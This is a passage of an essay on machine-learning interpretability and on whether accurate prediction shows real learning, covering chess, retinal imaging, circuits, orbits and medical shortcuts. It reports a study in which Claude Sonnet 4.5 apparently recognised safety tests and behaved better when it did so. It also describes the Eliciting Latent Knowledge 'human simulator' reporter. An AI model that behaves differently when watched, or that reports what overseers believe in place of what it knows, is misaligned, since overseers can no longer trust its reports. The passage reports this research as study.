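*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on how people use models they can and cannot follow. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, one group had no model to help them. The others had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some could see how it calculated the price while others could not. Everyone with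 a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed.

People who were shown how the two-fact model worked were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs. Still, on ordinary apartments, nearly everyone would have done better by copying the model.

The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's workings corrected this inflated price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

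In the third experiment, however, the 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw any model, and those who then saw the workings were no worse at correcting the errors than those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the workings again made people worse at correcting the price if they had no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

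These experiments were large, and the researchers had published their hypotheses in advance. But the experiments involved only ordinary people, one kind of model and a task with little at stake, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that doctors or judges might behave differently. They also point out that they could design the traps only because they could read the model and see how much it overvalued bathrooms. A black box would have taken much more work to probe.

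Most of the benefits that Rudin and Caruana describe went to people in that position. The pneumonia team read its rules before any patient depended on them, and the New York engineers had time to discuss the models with the people who built them. The apartment experiments give reason to doubt that a judge will spot an error, or notice that the score omits the seriousness of the charge, just because she can see the formula, but they do not count against this earlier use. She may do better if she first makes her own estimate, or if the software warns her when a case is unusual.

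## The view that what a model has learned can be extracted and taught

Rudin wants people to choose a readable model at the start, but other researchers would rather train the most accurate network they can and then find out what it has learned. They treat opacity as a research problem. If a network is right because it has picked up a real pattern, the pattern must be somewhere in its weights, and people who find it can write it down, test it and teach it to each other. They can then judge the pattern for themselves instead of relying only on the network's test record.

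For this to work, researchers must be able to isolate the pattern and people must be able to learn it. The best-known attempt to do both comes from chess.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can still be found in its network. AlphaZero had apparently learned some of the same concepts as people independently.

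A network's concepts may overlap least with human ones in the layers that contribute most to its performance. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

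Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack. They had to look for something more general than good moves, because an engine can also beat people through sheer calculation, which nobody can teach.

Like the engine in the endgame example, AlphaZero combines search with a neural network. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. A direction is another list, *v*, of the same length, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products (written *v* · *z*) gives a number for how strongly the concept is present. To find a direction, they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and a worse one from the same search, and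 solved this problem:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ belongs to the position after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ to the position after *t* moves of the worse line. Apart from the trivial solution where *v* is all zeros, the solution is the simplest direction along which the preferred line always scores at least as high as the worse one. When AlphaZero seemed to prefer a line because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

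The researchers looked for ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since ideas that separate the two versions probably developed late in training. They found many candidates and used two filters to remove most of them.

To test whether each concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They collected example positions for the concept and chose a version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. If the direction represented a usable idea, the student should improve on the unseen examples, and do so faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

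To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from a set of basic patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in the human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

In one of the positions that illustrate a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black a chance to recover, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

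Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn such concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

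| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. All four improved, but four people and about a hundred answers are a small sample. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder check gives weaker evidence. If each of the ten results that changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, at least eight would have improved about one time in eighteen.

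The grandmasters may also have learned the more general lesson that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but they think players at this level always look for such moves. Unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks trained on random positions, the grandmasters had no comparison group. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate the two explanations.

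Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It is decent evidence that the best human players can learn to find some moves they used to miss. It cannot show how much of AlphaZero's chess is teachable, because the researchers had filtered out nearly everything that a student network did not learn quickly.

It is also unclear how far the grandmasters understood what they had learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then put it on that square. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn has moved. A strong player can follow every step of this. But Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the position has in common with another puzzle for the same concept, in which White prepares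 to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The grandmasters could apply the idea to new cases, but nobody could say what it was, so they met only some of the standards that Hills and others set for understanding.

### Men's and women's eyes

In medicine, people have put part of a network's knowledge into words. Eye doctors had spent their careers looking at photographs of the retina without suspecting that these showed whether the patient was a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients that could detect the difference. It scored 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, both for 12,026 British volunteers and for 999 patients of an American eye-screening service. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, it would correctly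 identify which was which 97% of the time.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the finding with a network that clinicians trained without writing code. The network scored 0.93 and classified 86.5% of photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs from a London eye hospital. There, it was correct for 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, and 85.4% of eyes without it, so the fovea probably carries some of the information.

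Neither team could say which features the networks used. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that matter most to the output. When the network predicted sex, the maps mainly marked the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* that even an accurate heat map shows only where a network's information comes from. The feature could be the disc's size, its colour, the sharpness of its edge or something with no name.

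The same group had earlier avoided this problem by using pictures of the network's workings only as a source of guesses, as Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained their own network, studied its heat maps, and had software alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained extra vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc. From these images they wrote 14 hypotheses that anyone could check by measuring photographs, without using the network. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. Men's retinas had more branching points, more branches, a greater total length of blood vessels, greater vessel coverage in the upper quarter on the temple side, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

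The team then tested whether people could learn to see this. Twenty-six ophthalmologists tried to pick the man's photograph from each pair. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing, and 65.9% of the time after about 15 minutes of training. Thirty-one people with no experience of such pictures went from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas made no difference. Delavari and colleagues compare this with telling male from female day-old chicks. That task usually takes long practice, but in an earlier experiment novices performed like professionals after being told which feature to look for. The hard part may be finding the rule, and a network could help with that.

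Each of the five features differs only slightly between men and women. In the second test, the average man had 349 branching points and the average woman 333, but the numbers varied by more than 50 within each sex. Looking at the network led people to these features, but the study did not establish that the network relied on them. The participants may also have picked up other cues, because their training included 50 practice pairs with the right answers.

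Training seems to have given the doctors only part of the networks' ability. They scored 66% at choosing between two photographs, compared with 73% for the small network that inspired their training and 97% for Poplin's network. The figures are roughly comparable because the doctors' test measures the same thing as the networks' scores, although the photographs differed.

Measuring more features helps. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, use a formula that combines 42 measurements of vessel angles, colours and disc shape to identify the sex of people over 40 with 80.4% accuracy. Women tend to have more oval discs, vessels that run closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc. Yamashita and colleagues compare their result with the network's 97% and conclude that their measurements may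 be missing something. That is probably true, but the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 97% measures how often the network ranks a pair of photographs, one from each sex, in the right order. If its ratings for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, it would be right about 91% of the time on single photographs.

Women's retinas are also thinner in the centre, even after adjusting for eye length, according to *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026). This may be part of what the networks detect, though a photograph records thickness indirectly at best. After nine years of work, researchers have gone from no explanation to a partial one.

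### Taking a small network apart

The eye researchers made guesses and checked them against photographs, whereas researchers in **mechanistic interpretability** examine the inside of the network. They pick something the network does, work out what its internal numbers represent, and propose a procedure that would turn one set of numbers into the next. They then test the proposal by changing parts of the network and observing whether its output changes as predicted.

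The standard example is a network trained, like Freeborn's, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule such a network uses once it stops memorising.

Imagine a clock face with 113 marks, numbered from 0 to 112. To add 110 and 5, turn the hand 110 marks from the top and then another 5. It passes the top and stops at 2, which is the right remainder. The network has no hand to turn, but it can store a hand's position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The school formulas for the sum of two angles then give the position after both turns:

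cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle the hand moves for each unit. The first layer of weights turns each number into its cosine and sine. The middle of the network multiplies them together, and the last step gives every possible answer *c* a score of

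cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is highest, at 1, when *c* is the correct remainder, because the hand has then gone round a whole number of times.

A single hand that moves one mark per unit would barely separate the right answer, 2, from the wrong answer 3, which is only about 3 degrees away and scores 0.998 instead of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail therefore used five faster hands, which move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit, and added up their scores. No wrong answer lines up with all five hands. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answer 3 scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

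As evidence for this account, Nanda and colleagues found that nearly all the structure in the network's first layer lay at a few frequencies, and that the activity of its middle units closely matched the products in the formulas. The network also failed when they deleted the five frequencies, but its answers were no worse when they deleted everything else.

This is about as complete as an explanation of a neural network gets. The procedure fits in three lines and a student can check it, though reading the weights one by one would not have revealed it. As with Othello-GPT, much of the opacity disappeared once somebody found the right description.

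The example is also unusually favourable. The network is tiny and does one thing, and the researchers already knew the right answers and had good reason to expect an exact rule. The explanation may not apply to other networks, even similar ones. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design can use another procedure for the same kind of task.

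### Features and circuits in language models

A language model has billions of weights and no single task, so researchers first need to find the parts to explain. Single units are poor candidates. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability papers from the AI company Anthropic, networks often use one unit to represent many unrelated concepts. The same unit might respond to legal citations, Korean text and the names of birds.

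A common remedy is a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a mixture of many more ingredients, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. If *x* is the list of numbers in some layer, training looks for features *d*₁, *d*₂, … and amounts *f*₁, *f*₂, … that make this sum small:

‖*x* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

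The first part is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second part penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets how heavily. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature in one version of Claude that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they turned the feature up far beyond its normal range, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

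A circuit is a set of parts that work together to produce some behaviour. An early example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. One part of the circuit marks each word with the word before it. If "Mrs Okafor" has appeared earlier in a document and the model has just read "Mrs" again, another part finds "Okafor", which is marked "Mrs", and raises its probability as the next word. The Transformer Circuits Thread includes a 2022 paper on the hypothesis that such heads are the main way language models learn from examples in their input.

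Circuits can also involve steps that the model never writes down. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas active between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model used the intermediate step, since a model that had only memorised "Dallas, so Austin" would not have responded this way.

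But the same team reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and following a circuit could take a person hours even for a short prompt. Sparse autoencoders also lose information, so their lists of features are incomplete. When OpenAI's researchers passed GPT-4's activity through a very large autoencoder in 2024, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

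### From complete explanation to useful tools

These difficulties have led some of the field's leaders to lower their aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several companies and universities, still lists basic questions about method as unsolved. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why the team now judges its work by whether it helps with testable safety tasks on current models. In 2025 the team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler probe.

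One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests. The researchers found directions in the model's activity associated with this recognition. When they suppressed those directions and reran the tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They learned something important about their tests without explaining how the model works as a whole.

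Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published six months before Lindsey's update, described sparse autoencoders, an older method, as a valuable tool.

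Anthropic calls one of its translation tools a natural language autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. In Anthropic's version the code is readable text, so a person can read a sentence instead of thousands of numbers. This is much closer to teaching than a diagram of circuits is.

This is a mixed result for the view that opacity is a solvable problem. Researchers are getting more useful information out of large models than ever, but for now they have put off the goal of explaining one completely. Anyone can check the arithmetic in the clock explanation, whereas the reader of a translated thought has to know whether the translation is right.

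### When people cannot check the answers

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation in California, described the general form of this problem in December 2021. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action, and people choose actions whose predicted video looks good. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the video would look fine. The system may still represent the theft internally, because predicting what happens next requires tracking what is really in the room. This would be latent knowledge, meaning information the system has but does not reveal in its normal output.

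An obvious solution is to train an additional part, the reporter, to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the right answers in cases they could judge, and training would reward the reporter for matching them. But at least two very different reporters would do well:

- A **direct translator** finds what the system represents about the diamond and reports it.
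- A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

Suppose people label 10,000 training cases and get all of them right. The translator and the simulator both score 100%, so training does not favour the translator. Their answers differ only when the camera fools people, which is when the reporter matters most. If the thief's trick appears in ten of the training cases and people wrongly label the diamond as safe, the translator loses marks on those ten while the simulator still scores 100%. Training then favours reporting what people would believe over what the system has worked out.

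Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered ways to train a reporter that translates what a network knows, rather than one that predicts what a human observer would believe. One was to penalise complicated reporters, since a model of a human observer seems complicated to build. However, a network may represent the world so differently from people that translating is even more complicated. The researchers looked for a method that would work even in the worst case, and found a possible counterexample to each of their proposals.

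Other researchers look for methods that work in typical cases. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess study with this effort and cites Collin Burns, who argued that methods that need no human labels should still work on systems that outperform people. Burns's method searches a language model's activity for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, since only one of them can be true. This avoids training on people's mistakes, but the method could still find a direction that tracks what a typical person would believe, because that also gives opposite answers.

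The successes described earlier could all be checked against answers that did not depend on anyone's opinion. A chess plan wins or fails to win, a patient's sex is in the medical records, and anyone can compute a remainder. Extraction is hardest to trust where no such check exists, which is often where people would most like to learn from a machine.

Natural language autoencoders partly guard against fluent descriptions that have no connection to the model's activity, because the text must contain enough information to rebuild the numbers it came from. But a machine does the rebuilding, so the text could carry that information in a way that a human reader would misunderstand.

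### New words for machine concepts

Translation is also difficult when a machine's concept has no human equivalent. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by using puzzles instead of descriptions, and noted that any description in ordinary language would tend to resemble ideas people already have. Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, has since helped develop two proposals for dealing with the problem.

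In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words. A good new word would be general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be precise. People already invent words to communicate with each other, such as "doomscrolling", which names a habit that used to take a sentence to describe.

Researchers give a language model a new word by adding an entry to its vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents that entry. The training examples show the behaviour the word should stand for. In their demonstrations, one invented word controlled the length of a model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. These demonstrations taught human concepts to a machine. They did not test the other half of the idea, which is to attach a word to something the model already represents and people do not.

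A follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to define the new words. The researchers tested each definition by giving it to a model in place of the new word and checking whether it produced the same behaviour. Some definitions that worked contained terms that looked unrelated to a human reader, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms. People may therefore misunderstand a model's description of itself, because a word may affect the model's behaviour in ways that its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest.

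The other proposal relies on conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim and colleagues, including Nanda, suggest that a language model should act as a teacher that keeps track of what a learner already understands and adapts its explanations. Schut and colleagues had wanted something similar for chess, so that a grandmaster could try a different move and see how AlphaZero would refute it, which the fixed puzzles did not allow.

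Kim and colleagues accept that talking with a model gives a less complete picture than examining its internal workings, and that it is poorly suited to high-stakes safety work because a deceptive model could mislead the learner. They would judge a model's teaching by how much the learner comes to understand. The chess and eye experiments tested this in a simple way, by giving people new cases without the machine's help.

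## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned how the world works?

A network can predict accurately without containing anything true about its subject. For example, it may tell sick patients from healthy ones because the two groups went to different hospitals. A researcher who examined that network to learn about disease would learn only about the hospitals' equipment.

If a coincidence in the data can make a model's predictions accurate, then its success is poor evidence of knowledge. This weakens Weinberger's case for machine knowledge, which starts from the models' success. Computational reliabilists can still trust a network that relies on such a coincidence, but only while the coincidence lasts, and tests on similar data will not show when it is about to end.

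### Link uncertainty

In 2022 Sullivan argued that **link uncertainty**, rather than opacity, is often what keeps people from understanding a subject with the help of a model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting what the model has learned to the real causes of what it predicts. She compared two image networks that were built with roughly the same method and are about equally opaque. One, from 2017, distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles, and it outperformed dermatologists on new pictures. The other, from 2018, sorts photographs of faces by whether the person is gay or heterosexual. Its makers hoped it would support a theory about the hormonal origins of sexual orientation.

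Sullivan thinks people learn more from the melanoma network than from the face network, and opacity can't explain the difference because both are opaque. Sullivan's explanation is that doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, while the supposed connection between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. The face network might have been accurate because of hairstyles, glasses or camera angles, and its accuracy score could not rule this out.

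A model that predicts its data accurately can also be wrong about the world because the data contain errors. In a study of racial bias in American police stops, the records gave each person's race as the officer had perceived it. The researchers thought that people's own answers, or a third person's judgement of the licence photograph, might contain fewer errors. If officers misjudged people's race, a model could fit their records perfectly and still be wrong about bias.

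In her later paper, Sullivan adds that people should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. She wants strong evidence for the face network because people used earlier theories about reading character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and because gay people face discrimination in much of the world. When the stakes are high, she also wants more insight into the model's inner workings, which softens her earlier claim. This is sensible advice about when to accept a model, but the stakes don't change what the model has learned.

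*Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes more pessimistic views. Srećković and colleagues argue that machine learning searches only for correlations and that opacity prevents researchers from seeing which ones it has found. If researchers cannot tell which correlation a network relies on, they cannot design an experiment to check whether that correlation is causal.

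This is a problem even for the melanoma example. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, a network could learn to look for the ruler. The medical evidence shows that a mole's appearance matters, but not that this network uses it. Opacity therefore makes link uncertainty harder to reduce. Sullivan still seems right that transparency would not be enough, since a face model that anyone could understand would support the hormone theory no better than an opaque one.

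Kawamleh objects that an accurate model can still fail under new conditions. A network that replaced part of a climate model was very accurate in testing, but it failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4°C, beyond the temperatures in its training data. Kawamleh argues that it failed because nothing in it represents the physical processes. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, may have avoided this problem because biologists had already collected nearly every basic type of structure, so few new cases are unlike its training examples. It can predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain without the haem group that the chain needs in nature. Some biologists conclude that it has learned the results of folding and not the process.

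### Planets and the law of gravity

Kepler could predict the positions of the planets very well using ellipses. Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses, as well as tides and falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

A network with 109 million weights, of the type used in chatbots, learned to predict planets' positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at regular intervals, and the network predicted the next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had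 not moved.

Several methods could produce such forecasts, so Vafa and colleagues gave the network a new task. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it briefly again, on examples of the force that pulls a planet towards its sun, then checked its estimates of the forces missing from those examples. A network that already represented gravity should need only a few examples. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's estimates of the rest were poor.

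They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of planet and sun and *r* is the distance between them. Five random samples of the network's answers gave five different formulas, among them

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

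Three of the five do not contain *r*. If they were true, the pull on a planet would be the same at any distance from its sun.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar examples. The formula search then returned Newton's law for all five samples, which shows that the task was feasible and the search worked.

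The safer conclusion from the five formulas is that the network's answers followed no simple law of force, not that the network stored five laws. All five formulas came from one fine-tuned network, and when no short formula fits a set of answers well, chance may determine which one fits best.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. Like Othello-GPT, their networks nearly always predicted a legal next move. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often produced an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training on moves alone does little to make a network distinguish them.

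They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path and the true force at ten points on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor, although all three could presumably have recited Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models are far stronger, so it is weak evidence of how they would do.

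### Two replies to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the network failed to learn Newton's law and explain why. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. At the start of training, the numbers that represented neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network had to learn from examples which bins lie next to each other. It learned this only roughly (R² of 0.86), and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

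Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves. They added noise to the past positions, because otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. But the network still did not work with forces until they also limited how many past positions it could use. Two are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)²

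The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the bend that gravity causes. A network that has only two past positions must work out that bend, and a weighted sum of its internal numbers gave the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). A network with 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. A weighted sum of its internal numbers gave the dimensions of the ellipse about as accurately (0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9).

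The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits better, because a curve fitted to many points is less affected by noise. The more accurate network in this experiment was therefore the one that worked like Kepler, by fitting curves. The orbits were simple, with a single sun of fixed mass, but the result is direct evidence that greater accuracy need not bring a network closer to the underlying law. It also fits the question Vafa and colleagues set out to ask, which Vafa describes in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* as whether AI had made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether it could.

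Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to this test because fine-tuning changes the network being tested. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, fitting only a weighted sum of its internal numbers to estimate the force. On orbits outside the training range, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 when the same method was applied to the raw positions. After fine-tuning, the network's correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and the network had lost some of its information about speed and distance.

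Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues examined networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. The researchers could learn almost nothing about the explosion's energy from the networks' internal numbers, but after fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71. Fine-tuning had itself taught the networks about the energy, so the higher correlation didn't show that they had learned it beforehand.

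Vafa and colleagues probably underestimated what their network contained. But Liu's ellipse-fitting network also allowed a fairly good estimate of the force, so a correlation of 0.91 does not show that a network *uses* forces to predict. To show that, researchers would have to change the network's internal representation of the force and see whether its predictions change to match, as was done with the board in Othello-GPT.

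### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The orbit network learned something about orbits, but some medical networks seem to owe much of their accuracy to facts unrelated to the patient's body. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from these two institutions, where guessing gives 0.5, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital network, in Indiana.

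Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, so ranking patients by institution alone achieved an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network could have used the same shortcut, because another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each institution. The clues to the hospital included the labels that mark the patient's left or right side.

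Tested on each institution separately, the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when every patient comes from the same one, so part of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When the rates were equal at the two institutions that supplied the data, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new X-rays from those institutions. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score rose on new X-rays from those two but not on the ones from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the size of the gap between the two scores is uncertain. Still, a bigger test at the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the calculation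 for 3,000 error-free tests assumes that new patients resemble the old ones.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reached a similar conclusion about networks that detect COVID-19. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, they built a network representative of those in dozens of studies, made hundreds of variants of it and found that performance dropped on new datasets.

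Such drops are common. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which performance fell in 81% of published tests on outside data, and by 0.10 or more in about a quarter. Yet only 6% to 13% of papers on AI in medical imaging include an outside test, according to *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*.

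However, a drop in performance does not prove that the network used a shortcut. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a network that correctly cleared 94% of people without the condition in its own tests but only 70% at a new site. The new patients were elderly accident victims, whose bodies may have looked different. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a network for 15 eye diseases that scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in its own tests but was right about only 64.7% of 68 cases in a clinic. One reason was that pictures of the same patient had ended up in both the training set and the test set, so recognising patients could raise the network's test score. Another was that half the people in the clinic were healthy, compared with about a fifth of the test pictures.

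### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Models also fail in Go, where messy data can't be the reason, as it might be in medicine. The best Go programs work from the exact rules and generate as much clean data as they need by playing against themselves. They are far stronger than any human. Yet when researchers trained an opponent solely to find weaknesses in one of the strongest programs, they found a way to beat it in most games.

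In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent let the program build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. The program played as if the ring were safe until it could no longer be saved. Apart from this trick, the opponent played poorly enough for amateurs to beat it. Amateurs could also learn the trick and use it to defeat the program without a computer's help, and it worked against other leading Go programs.

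Developers responded by training programs on games of this kind. This protected well against the original trick, but researchers who trained new opponents against the repaired programs found further ways to win. Switching to a different type of network did not solve the problem either.

The programs had evidently not learned the general rule that beginners learn for judging which groups are safe, although their judgements agreed with that rule in almost every normal game. No human champion has had to face an opponent that practised against an exact copy of her for millions of games, so people might turn out to have similar weaknesses. But a champion who lost to the ring trick once would probably see what had happened and not fall for it again.

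### Pendulums in an earthquake

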